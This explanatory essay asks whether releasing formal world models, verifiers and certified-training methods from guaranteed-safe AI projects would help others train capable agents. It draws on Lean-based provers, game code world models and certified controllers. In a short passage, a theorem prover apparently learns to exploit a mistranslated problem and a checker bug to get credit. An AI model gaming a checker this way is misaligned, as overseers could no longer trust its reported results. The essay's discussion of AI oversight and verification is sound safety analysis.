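# Publishing formal world models and agent training methods: the risk of speeding up AI capabilities

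## What are formal world models, and why might publishing them be risky?

A formal world model is a mathematical description of some part of the world, with exact rules for how its state changes. People can audit it, and computer programs can reason about it. Several AI safety researchers want to build such models so that they can check what an AI agent would do before it acts. The job is large, and they hope that many institutions, perhaps many countries, will share it, partly because outsiders have more reason to trust a check they can inspect. But an accurate world model is also useful for training agents. A company or government that obtained the model could train its own agents in it and leave out the safety check. The size of this risk depends on what a project releases and to whom.

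### Agents, models and proofs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, improves by trial and error. At each step the agent observes all or part of the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action*, and receives a number called the *reward*. It chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*, which is often a neural network. For example, an agent might run a large battery on an electricity grid. The state includes the battery's charge, the demand for power and the grid's frequency; the actions are charging and discharging; the reward is the money earned each minute. Training means running the agent through many days of operation and shifting its policy towards choices that brought in more reward. Grid operators would not let an untrained agent do this on a real grid, so it trains in a simulated setting called a *training environment*.

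The reward measures what the battery's owner wants more of, but it doesn't rule anything out. To rule outcomes out, one needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what the agent must or must not bring about, usually a bound on the probability of harm. For the battery, the specification might be that the chance of the agent's actions pushing the frequency out of its safe band in any year must stay below one in 100,000. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that without a world model one can verify only how an agent's outputs relate to its inputs. The battery agent's only outputs are "charge" and "discharge", and the harm comes from what happens afterwards.

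Their appendix gives the definitions in symbols. Let *S* be the set of world states, *A* the actions and *O* the observations. A world model is then a function

*m* : *S* × *A* → P(Δ(*O* × *S*))

Here Δ(*O* × *S*) stands for the probability distributions over the next observation and state, and the P in front means the model returns a set of them, which may contain only one. The set represents uncertainty that can't be quantified. If engineers can't say how likely households are to switch on their heating at six o'clock, the model can include every plausible probability, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. A policy π turns the history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and a *verifier* is an algorithm that computes or estimates this value. The system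 counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a range fixed in advance.

Finding a proof that the value is acceptable may take an enormous amount of computation, but an untrusted AI system can do it. The system must output a *certificate*, data that lets a simple program, the *checker*, confirm that the agent meets the specification within the given world model. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough. People then have to trust the checker, the specification and the world model, but not the agent or the system that found the proof.

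Trusting the world model is the hard part, since a safety proof is only as good as the model it relies on. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over *n* steps in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this bound falls to about 90% over 1,000 steps. Anyone who wants useful guarantees therefore has a strong reason to make the model accurate, which would also make it more attractive to outsiders as a training environment.

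A *learned world model*, by contrast, is a neural network trained to predict what happens next, and nobody has written out its rules for inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues place world models on a scale. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have audited in full are higher, even if a machine proposed them, and models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law are higher still. Machine learning can therefore contribute a lot to a formal model. A language model may even write it, provided that the result is a program people can read and correct.

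This effort is needed because learned models tend to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, which would invalidate a guarantee based on them. It's less clear that such errors would ruin training. Someone who only wants a capable agent doesn't need the audit and may find a learned model good enough, in which case publishing a formal one would help them less than it first appears.

### The Open Agency Architecture

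*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* is the more ambitious of the two proposals behind the question. It is a draft by David Dalrymple, who writes online as "davidad" and later went to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to run its Safeguarded AI programme. The term "open agency" comes from Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher who had argued against giving large tasks to one opaque agent. In Drexler's scheme, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people help to choose, and separate agents carry out bounded pieces of the work.

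In 2023, Kolly and Segerie explained Dalrymple's version in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which he proofread. The plan starts with a shared model, which language models close to human-level generality would draft from the scientific literature. That literature contains about two million papers, of which only a handful matter much. Human experts would then verify the draft line by line. The model would connect different scales, so it would include molecules when a robot is running a chemistry experiment but mostly leave them out otherwise. Software similar to Git, which programmers use to track changes, would record every edit and which parties had approved it.

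The same parties also have to agree on what they want and write it in the model's formal language. Most of their demands would be prohibitions, such as one against raising anyone's probability of dying. A few would describe the system's task.

The project would then train an agent by reinforcement learning inside the model, with a reward that combines these demands. Once the agent performs well enough, the project would use automated proof tools to try to bound how likely it is to violate each demand. The project would produce several policies this way, work out what each stakeholder could expect from each one, and choose between them with a formal bargaining procedure. Before deploying the chosen policy, people would attack it in tests and try to interpret how it works.

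In deployment, the chosen policy would mostly write specifications for narrower agents, which would train in simulators that run small pieces of the world model at higher resolution. The policy and the narrower agents would all work under time limits. Kolly and Segerie suggest a week for the policy and a minute for the agents, whereas in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a "founding coalition" would set the policy's limit, possibly at decades.

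Dalrymple's plan includes training agents in the model at two points. An outsider who trained agents in the model would be following the plan without the agreement, the proof or the time limit.

It is unclear whether anyone can build the full model. Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider, but a reader who later reviewed Kolly and Segerie's post found that comparison very implausible. Kolly and Segerie call the plan crazy, though they add that the problem is crazy hard too. The plan relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoning about the worst case across many possible models, and they pass on a claim that only three people in the world fully understand the series of texts that sets it out. This is an obstacle to a multilateral project, because auditing by many countries doesn't mean much if their experts can't understand the theory. For the near future,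 then, the models worth worrying about are probably those of single domains, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, rather than a simulation of everything.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, describes a family of approaches that includes Dalrymple's plan. Each approach combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification should express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to produce a number or a proof, whereas ordinary testing can show only that no failures were observed. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and where feasible it should err on the side of allowing for too many possible effects rather than too few.

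Erring in that direction affects the risk of release. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest listing things a person might do and requiring the agent to be safe against all of them. Such a model can support a proof while containing little information about what people will do. An agent trained in it would learn to be cautious, but not much about how to influence customers or voters. Models of machines and molecules can be far more exact.

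The framework also lets a company use an agent it trained elsewhere, because agents only have to be verified against the world model, whereas Dalrymple's plan requires them to train in it. Some of the world models in the paper's examples would hardly interest a rival. For a system that translates programs between languages and proves the translations equivalent, the world model is the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. But for a medical diagnosis agent, it is a model of the human body and the environmental causes of disease, which people could easily want for other purposes.

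The same paper also contains an argument against secrecy. Regulators and the public can challenge a developer's assumptions only if they can see them, and parties that distrust one another can still accept a certificate that each can check. Because a world model consists mostly of assumptions, keeping it secret removes much of the approach's appeal.

### The 2023 exchange

Soon after Dalrymple's plan reached a wider audience, a reader raised this question under the explanatory post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety debate takes place. The reader asked whether building the models through an open, multilateral process would risk accelerating AI capabilities, since others could presumably use them to train and improve their own reinforcement-learning agents, or whether regulation was expected to come with the project so that only the consortium could use the model.

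Gabin Kolly, who co-wrote the post, replied that the models "don't need to be open and public, and probably shouldn't be". He conceded that keeping them closed makes the project harder, because it is difficult to coordinate internationally and involve many researchers while guarding against theft or a leak. As one exception, he said open source might be acceptable if training in the simulation were so expensive that no other group could afford it.

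That was Kolly's own opinion. He gave a "very simplified, probably wrong" version of what Dalrymple would say only in answer to the reader's other question, whether the model would have to include economics and politics. So the exchange doesn't show that Dalrymple favors secrecy. It is also only a few sentences in a comment thread, with no estimate of how large the risk is or how expensive "very expensive" would have to be.

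The exception fits poorly with the plan. Kolly and Segerie list among its assumptions that the simulation won't need too much computing power, since the project has to train an agent in it. Kolly's condition for openness would hold only if the consortium could afford that computing and nobody else could, even as computing got cheaper. How likely that is depends on how costs change over time, which the comment doesn't discuss.

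He guessed that Dalrymple thinks the project needs a detailed model of physics and chemistry but only a coarser one of economics and politics, with no need to simulate millions of people. If that's right, the model would be most detailed in the sciences where someone with bad intentions has the most to gain from detail.

### What a project could release

A project of this kind produces many separate things, or *artefacts*, and could publish some and hold back others. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of how useful each would be to someone with no interest in safety.

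| Artefact | What it is | What an outsider might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling language | The notation and software for writing world models | Quicker construction of their own models, in any domain |
| Domain model | The formal description of one area, such as a grid or the human body | A training environment, plus the science in it |
| Specification | The statement of which outcomes are unacceptable | Little capability, though perhaps a list of weak points |
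| Checker and certificates | The small trusted program and the data it accepts or rejects | Very little beyond the ability to check |
| Proof-finding tools | AI systems that search for certificates | Stronger automated reasoning, useful far from safety |
| Training method | The algorithm and recipe that produce a policy | A way to train agents in other environments |
| Code | Working simulators and training software | Months of engineering saved |
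| Trained weights | The numbers that make up a finished policy | The capability itself |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that readable world models may be easier to build than readable agents, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. The chess example also helps with ordering the rows. Someone who has the policy's weights can start playing, while someone who has only the rules still has to find a training method and pay for the computing. The risks in different rows also add up, because a domain model that is fairly harmless alone is more useful to a group that already has the training method and the code.

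People often confuse three different harms when discussing this risk. One is *acceleration*, in which a capability arrives earlier than it would have without the release. Suppose a robotics company downloads a published model of factory machinery, trains its agents in it, and has robots that can run an assembly line a year sooner than it otherwise would. The company has no bad intent and breaks no rules. The harm, if there is any, is that everyone else has a year less to prepare.

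*Misuse* is deliberate harmful use, and it can happen without the field moving any faster. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes, as one application, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and refuses sequences that could help to make a pathogen. Its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. A person who wanted a dangerous sequence could use the same model to search for the structures it rates as most harmful. One such person is enough to cause harm, and slower general progress in AI would not stop them.

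*Loss of secrecy* happens when an artefact that a project meant to share only with approved parties becomes available to others. Suppose 20 institutes share a chemistry model under an agreement, and a copy from one of them turns up on a public server. Even if nobody ever uses it to train an agent or look for a poison, the institutes can no longer choose who has it. If they later find a dangerous use, they can correct only their own copies.

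## How can a published world model help others train more capable agents?

A group that downloads a formal world model already has most of a training environment. It can build a simulator by writing a program that applies the model's rules repeatedly. Training also needs a score, which the program can compute from the specification by subtracting points whenever a forbidden outcome occurs. If the project has also released its checker, the group can reward only policies that come with a valid certificate. An agent is much less likely to get a valid certificate by luck than a good average score over some simulated runs. Published papers often provide the training method, but the group still has to pay for the computing.

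### One file, several uses

Suppose that a water tank overflows at level 4. Each hour a pump can remove 1, and then the level rises by 1 with probability 0.5. The whole world model fits in a few lines:

```
start:      level = 0
each hour:  if the pump is on and level > 0, level = level - 1
            with probability 0.5, level = level + 1
            if level = 4, the tank has overflowed
```

The owner requires the chance of an overflow within 10 hours to stay below 1%. If the pump never runs, the tank overflows when the level rises in at least 4 of the 10 hours. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns of rises, 1 has no rise, 10 have one, 45 have two and 120 have three. The other 848 end in an overflow, so the probability is 848/1,024, or about 83%, far above the 1% limit.

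A better policy is to pump whenever the level is 3. Its certificate is the list of levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. The checker confirms that the tank starts at a listed level and is still at one after any single hour. From 0, 1 or 2 the level rises by at most 1, and from 3 the pump lowers it to 2 before it can rise again. None of the eight possible transitions reaches 4, so the tank never overflows.

Suppose someone has the file but no policy. They write a short program that simulates the tank thousands of times and lets an agent try the pump at random. The program subtracts 1 point for an overflow and 0.01 for each hour of pumping. At level 3, the agent loses half a point on average in the next hour alone if it leaves the pump off, but only 0.01 if it switches the pump on. The agent soon learns the safe policy without anyone writing it down. It pumps at level 3 and leaves the pump off at lower levels,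 where pumping would use electricity too early.

One change to the training program makes the agent learn the opposite, without any change to the world model. If an overflow adds 1 point instead of subtracting 1, the agent leaves the pump off and floods the floor 83% of the time. This doesn't help a saboteur much, since anyone can leave a pump off without training an agent. A model of a national grid would be more useful to a saboteur, who could search it in private for the few switches that would cause a blackout.

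The checker is useful for training because simulated runs can make a bad policy look good. A policy that overflows in 2% of runs breaks the owner's limit, yet 50 simulated runs will show no overflow about 36% of the time. The checker rejects this policy every time because it uses the rules instead of a sample. Its weakness for training is that it outputs only pass or fail, so an agent that never produces an acceptable certificate scores zero however close it came.

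### Lean as a training environment

Mathematics already has a public system that works this way in Lean, an open programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Leonardo de Moura developed it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and mathematicians then adopted it and built a shared library of definitions and theorems, called Mathlib, so that nobody has to start from scratch. The terms used for formal world models fit Lean fairly well. The rules of logic are the model, a theorem is the specification and a finished proof is the certificate. The checker is Lean's *kernel*, a small piece of code that checks the proof for gaps.

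*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used Lean to train its agent AlphaProof. The state is what the agent may assume and what it still has to prove. An action is a *tactic*, a short command for one step of the proof, and Lean responds with the new state. The agent loses 1 point for each tactic, so it learns to look for short proofs. The episode ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or time runs out. A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how much work remains, and a search program uses the proposals and estimates to explore many lines of proof.

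Mathlib also gave the agent examples to copy. Before reinforcement learning began, Hubert and colleagues trained the network to imitate human-written proofs from the library, using about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics. A project that published certificates and policies along with its world model would give others similar examples.

People had translated far too few problems into Lean for AlphaProof to practise on, so a language model turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. A bad translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 20 days on 4,000 of Google's AI chips. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates variants and trains on them before returning to the original.

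At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, spending two to three days on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also trained a prover in Lean and released its weights. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had a general language model outline each proof, leaving gaps for a smaller model to fill. They used the completed proofs as training examples. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the prover received a reward of 1 if Lean verified its proof and 0 otherwise. Each round had 256 problems, and the prover attempted each one 32 times. It could learn nothing from a problem it failed every time, so Ren and colleagues picked problems that were hard but that it could solve.

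The table gives scores on three sets of formal problems. MiniF2F consists mostly of school competition problems, the Olympiad set contains past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, and PutnamBench draws on an undergraduate competition. Hubert and colleagues kept some PutnamBench problems out of AlphaProof's training and recalculated DeepSeek's score on those problems.

| System | Computing per problem | MiniF2F | Olympiad set | PutnamBench, held-out part |
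|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Up to 8,192 attempts | 88.9% | no score | 5.3% |
| AlphaProof | 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| AlphaProof | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| AlphaProof, training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The MiniF2F scores come from slightly different versions of the test, but the gap on PutnamBench is too large for such differences to matter. Both teams used the same public language and library, so the gap must come from what they added. Hubert and colleagues think that training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most academic groups. Lean therefore gave the most help to groups that could already pay for everything else they needed.

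Models could also solve some competition problems without Lean. Ren and colleagues gave 15 problems from a school competition to DeepSeek's general model, which answered in ordinary language and got 8 right. The Lean prover, which had to produce full proofs but received the answers in advance, solved 6. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a company that only wanted correct answers had little need for Lean at that point.

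### How hard is the signal to fake?

Training pushes an agent towards whatever the checker accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. In a chat forum for Lean users, Rute and Zhu (2025) discussed a test problem that had been mistranslated into Lean. DeepSeek's prover solved it by exploiting the error, and they suggested that the prover may have learned to look for such errors during reinforcement learning. Rute (2025) also suspected that a software bug explained some surprising successes of DeepSeek's smaller model.

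Even the kernel can be wrong. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the Lean developers' account of a July 2026 incident. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It had no visible gaps but relied on a bug in the kernel. The developers pushed a fix one hour after another user reported the bug. That was fast, but Lean has thousands of users, and a checker for chemical plants would have far fewer people to notice its bugs.

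### Where AI mathematics stood in late 2026

Scores that looked impressive in 2025 were soon surpassed. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard from January 2026, when Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover had solved 668 of 672 problems at an average cost of $68 per problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released nine months earlier, had solved 47.

The larger results came in the autumn. In September OpenAI released a solution, with a proof in Lean, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s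 most famous problem* says is likely more than people have ever written in the language. No human can check that much. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the proof through the checker and reported "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have written the checker's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

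A proof can be valid but prove a different statement from the one intended. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with the Lean code and found that they don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but in a different way from the paper. For the Riemann Hypothesis, ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か 167年来の超難問、数学史を揺るがす可能性* reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves the statement as Mathlib defines it. A grid operator would have no such standard definition of "safe" to compare a specification with.

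It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from training in Lean and how much from using Lean to check finished work. The two are connected, because every proof that passes the check can become training material. e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, an article in the Czech business press, describes verified proofs as the highest-quality synthetic data AI companies can get, now that they are running out of good human text.

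### Agents that plan and train inside a program

Board and card games are one step closer to the physical world, since they have opponents, chance and hidden information. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading language model, the rules of a game in English and records of five matches. They asked it to write the game as a Python program, tested the program against the records, and sent the errors back for correction until every test passed or the budget ran out. Before each move, a planner used the program to simulate 1,000 possible continuations and chose the move that had turned out best.

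This agent beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing directly, in 9 of 10 games. That record overstates the agent's advantage in strategy, because Gemini often lost by attempting illegal moves. It forfeited all 200 matches of backgammon this way, and 189 of 200 in a chess variant that Lehrach and colleagues had invented. Connect Four is better evidence, because the agent won all 200 matches and only 3 of them by forfeit. It also won about 90% of matches in an enlarged version of tic-tac-toe, with no forfeits. The same language model plays much better when it writes down the rules and leaves the choice of moves to a search program.

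An appendix tests the mechanism from the tank example. Lehrach and colleagues trained agents with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for 10 million steps, entirely inside the programs Gemini had written. The results were mixed. In Connect Four, the trained agent won 92% of its matches against Gemini when it moved first but only 2% when it moved second, and it lost every match against the planner. This may be because it had practised only against an opponent that moved at random. So a program good enough to train in doesn't guarantee a strong agent, and for a small game it can be better to use a planner without training an agent. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that standard planners can use a correct program immediately.

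Gemini needed only two calls to write a correct model of Connect Four, so publishing that model would have saved a rival almost no work. After 500 calls, its model of the card game gin rummy still got more than a fifth of the test transitions wrong, probably because of the game's complicated scoring, and Lehrach and colleagues didn't try to train an agent in it. A published model helps outsiders most when they can't easily write a good one themselves, as with gin rummy or a chemical plant, which presumably has more complicated rules.

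Outsiders can also use learned world models, which need no written rules. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 agent (2025) learned to mine diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recordings of human play, by practising inside a neural network's imitation of the game. The company has also placed its SIMA 2 agent in scenes from Genie 3, a learned model that turns a text prompt into an explorable 3D world. A learned model is the obvious alternative to a formal one for skills like moving around and handling objects, where small errors in the physics may not matter much.

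### From mathematics to the physical world

Mathematics suits this kind of training because its rules don't have to match anything in the physical world. If the kernel works, any statement whose proof it accepts is a theorem. A certificate for a grid policy, however, holds only in the model of the grid. AlphaProof could learn from a badly translated problem, but an agent that practises on a badly described transformer learns to run equipment that doesn't exist. *Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof doesn't transfer far beyond mathematics and coding. AI models could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

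Chips and software fall somewhere between mathematics and fields like biology and economics, since engineers design them to follow exact rules. According to e15, investors hope for guarantees that a chip, or the software in an aircraft or a nuclear plant, will behave as specified. If training in formal models spreads beyond mathematics, it will probably reach chips and software well before biology or economics.

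Readers of Kolly and Segerie's post on Dalrymple's plan raised several objections to formally modelling the physical world. They were questioning whether the plan could ever guarantee safety, but their objections are also relevant to how useful the models would be to outsiders.

One reader, with years of experience simulating quantum chemistry, objected to the claim that the project "only" has to model quantum chemistry and the levels above it. Researchers can't reliably predict from simulation whether a material will be a superconductor, and simulating the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take days on hundreds of processor cores. This would obstruct training even more than certification, because a reinforcement-learning agent has to run the rules again and again, while a proof can sometimes reason about them without running them. If each of the 10 million steps in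 Lehrach and colleagues' experiment took a day, training would need about 27,000 years of machine time. An outsider could find the equations in any textbook but would need a fast way to approximate the answers. Another reader suggested that the natural tool for this would be a specialised neural network, like the AlphaFold system for protein structures. If so, the main risk in chemistry comes from publishing the fast approximation, and publishing the audited equations is fairly harmless.

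Another reader asked whether a model of a computer would have to include every *zero-day*, a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about. Someone suggested in reply that it wouldn't, because the project could reject, and penalise during training, any action unless the model rules out that the action exploits a flaw. That might work for safety, but it would forbid many useful actions. The model would also be nearly worthless to an attacker, because it would contain no actual flaws. Someone who wants to train a hacking agent can use real software, which is exact, takes little compute to run and is often public.

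A later reviewer doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory, and thought the plan would need to achieve at least that to be useful. This objection doesn't reduce the risk of releasing the model, because a manufacturer that wants robots to work 99% of the time doesn't need a proof. If the reviewer is right, a project could spend years on a factory model and fail to certify anything with it, but still have produced a good environment for training robots.

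### Accurate enough to train in

The tank example shows that a model can give wrong estimates and still be good enough to train an agent. Suppose the model puts the chance of a rise each hour at 0.5, but the true chance is 0.6. Its estimate for an unpumped tank is then 83%, when the real figure is about 95%. An agent trained in this model still pumps at level 3, and the tank still never overflows.

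Suppose instead that the model leaves out storms, which raise the level by 2 and arrive in 1 hour out of 100. A storm at level 2 floods the tank before the agent reacts, and the chance of an overflow within 10 hours is about 6%. That is well above the owner's limit, so the certificate is false. An outsider who only wants a decent pump controller may still be satisfied with 6%, because the alternative is more than 83%.

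So a rough model can be good enough for training long before it can support a certificate. The main counterargument is that the deliberate caution Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for safety models makes for poor training. The tank example supports this too. Engineers who don't know how often storms come might let the level rise by 0, 1 or 2 in any hour, with no probabilities attached. In the worst case, the level then goes to 2, 3 and 4 in the first three hours even if the pump never stops. Every policy fails the specification and gets the same score, so training against the worst case can't teach an agent to choose one policy over another.

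An outsider doesn't have to train against the worst case. They can edit one line, replacing "0, 1 or 2" with a guess about ordinary weather, and have a working simulator again. They must get that guess from somewhere else, because the cautious model includes what the pump does and how big the tank is, but not how often it rains. Caution therefore gives some protection, but only where the frequencies are the valuable part of the model.

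In one experiment, an agent played worse because its world model lacked a single rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a small board game with a tie-break rule that decides 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program without the rule matched the real game on every transition in a random test and on at least 98% of the states its planner visited. Yet an agent that planned with this program scored 40% against an opponent with the full rules, while an equally matched agent scored about 50%.

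For a safety case this is a serious failure, because accuracy on the test was perfect. If a random game triggers a rule with probability *r*, then *N* random games all miss it with probability (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For *r* = 2.5% and *N* = 100 that is about 8%, and for a rule that comes up once in 1,000 games it is about 90%. For a competitor, though, an agent that scores 40% against a fully informed opponent is still useful. The results can also be worse than that. In a small game with hidden information that Aguilar Martín also built, a wrong program passed all 8,156 checks and then lost every match.

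More data did not fix the problem. The language models encoded the tie-break rule when the instructions contained it, but never worked it out from examples, even those Aguilar Martín chose to illustrate it. This is a single preprint about small games and one family of models, and newer models may do better. But if the result holds more widely, an outsider would have the most trouble reproducing from data the rare rules that experts write down during an audit, such as what a valve does at a pressure it reaches once in ten years. A certificate also depends on these rules, so a project can't simply leave them out of the version it publishes.

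## What spreads when a training method is published?

An outsider who has a world model still needs a method for training an agent. Safety researchers are developing new methods because ordinary reinforcement learning often produces policies that nobody can certify. A company with no interest in safety would copy the parts of these methods that would improve any agent and leave out the parts that only restrict what an agent does.

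### Three routes to a certifiable policy

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the UK programme of that name, lists three ways to train a policy that can pass the check. One is to train on *counterexamples*, situations in which the verifier finds that the policy breaks the specification. In the earlier water tank example with rare storms, a policy that pumps only at level 3 fails when a storm arrives while the water is at level 2. The verifier reports this case, the training program starts many more runs from it, and the agent learns to pump at level 2 as well. The chance of an overflow within 10 hours then falls from about 6% to about 0.1%.

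The search for failures would help any agent. Only one in thousands of random runs may reach a situation that the agent handles badly, so a program that finds these situations directly saves a lot of training. A trading firm could replace "the tank overflows" with "the account loses money" and train its agent on the market conditions that the search finds. Only the safety specification and the requirement to keep going until a proof succeeds constrain the agent without also improving its performance.

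Another method leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action before it happens. The verifier checks whether a simple backup controller could still very likely bring the system back to safety after the proposed action. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, or if the verifier runs out of time, the backup takes over, which the previous check has already shown is very likely to work. In the tank without storms, the backup runs the pump. At level 2, the agent may leave the pump off, because the level will reach 3 at most and the pump can keep it from going higher. At level 3, the verifier blocks the agent from leaving the pump off.

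Nearly all of this only constrains the agent. The backup controller just has to be safe, so it adds nothing to the agent's skill. An outsider might use a fast verifier to look ahead and pick better actions, as Lehrach and colleagues' planner did with its game programs, but would have no use for the switch to the backup. The arrangement could still bring agents into use sooner, because a grid operator that would refuse a clever but unreliable agent might accept the same agent with a proven backup.

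The remaining route uses a *shield*, which applies the check during training. The shield estimates how likely each action is to lead to a violation, and blocks or penalises the risky ones. With a penalty, the agent gets feedback on a bad action immediately, instead of hours later when the tank overflows. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this *reward shaping*, and it can speed up learning whether the feedback is about safety or profit. Blocking only restricts what the agent can do, and may even leave it less skilled, because it never experiences what it should avoid.

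Dalrymple also describes a more ambitious shield with a *differentiable* verifier, which can calculate how a small change to the policy would change the risk. Training could use this calculation directly to make the policy safer. He doubts that such a verifier can be both sound and fast enough for a non-trivial world model. If someone did build one, it would probably be the part of the three routes most useful to outsiders, because they could use the same technique to calculate how to change a policy to earn more.

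In a later edition of the same thesis, Dalrymple replaced the subareas of the machine-learning work with four technical objectives. He also allowed methods without strict bounds, as long as they include adversarial training, in which one program searches for situations that make another fail. This brings the work closer to mainstream machine learning, where more people could use the results.

### What certified training has achieved

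The early results were modest. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to cross a square of nine rooms without touching the walls, while random noise disturbed every step. The state was just two numbers, the agent's position. They started each policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and then trained it together with a certificate, a function that gives every position a danger score. The score must fall on average at each step until the agent reaches its goal.

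An earlier method could not certify a policy for the whole journey. Žikelić and colleagues split the journey into shorter trips, with a limit of four hours of computing on each. Three of these trips made up a complete route. Their proven minimum success rates were 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33% for the whole route. The actual rate was probably much higher, since the agent hit no walls in the runs they plotted.

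Six months later, *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) reported proofs of far higher success rates, though the tasks were still small. It proved 99.9999% success for policies from several standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some of these proofs took about a minute, and one for a task with three state variables took about eight. The policies came from ordinary training, so a project doesn't always need a special training method to get a certificate.

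Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build the proof into the training. They divide the state space into cells, calculate the worst possible violation of the certificate's conditions in each cell, and train until the total is zero. Suppose the danger score is at most 1 wherever the agent might start and at least 100 wherever it would be unsafe. If the score also falls on average everywhere in between, the agent reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/100, or 99%. The method can train a controller and its certificate together, but it is practical only up to about five state variables because the number of cells grows so fast. For systems with ten or more, Kong and colleagues train the certificate on random samples. They can then be highly confident that its conditions hold everywhere except in a small region, where accidents could still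 happen.

The safety part of such a method is often a small addition to public algorithms. *BernBRS* (2026) adds one term to PPO, which has been public since 2017. The term penalises the network if small changes in its observations could produce a wide range of actions. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) likewise relies on off-the-shelf tools to bound what a network can output. Publishing methods like these would do little to speed up general AI.

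The best evidence on the other side comes from a method that repairs controllers after they fail the check. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) tests it on cruise control, where a car must not hit the one in front. The method calculates every state the car could reach. Where a crash is possible, it works backwards to a moment when a different action would still have prevented it, and changes the controller's action there while leaving most of the controller unchanged. It certified all five trained controllers as safe for an unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Part of the gain may reflect fewer crashes, if crashes reduce reward, but the safety procedure did make the controllers better at their ordinary task.

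The same program found problems that testing had missed. A controller for another simulated car had no accidents in 1,000 runs, yet it failed the check. The repair took 42 seconds and changed the controller's action in only 39 small regions. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the danger was real or came from the program's cautious approximations. All their systems have few state variables, and the method needs a controller with a finite number of regions and one action for each. It can't yet turn a powerful general AI model into a certifiable agent, as Dalrymple wants. A method that did this would probably include general advances in training.

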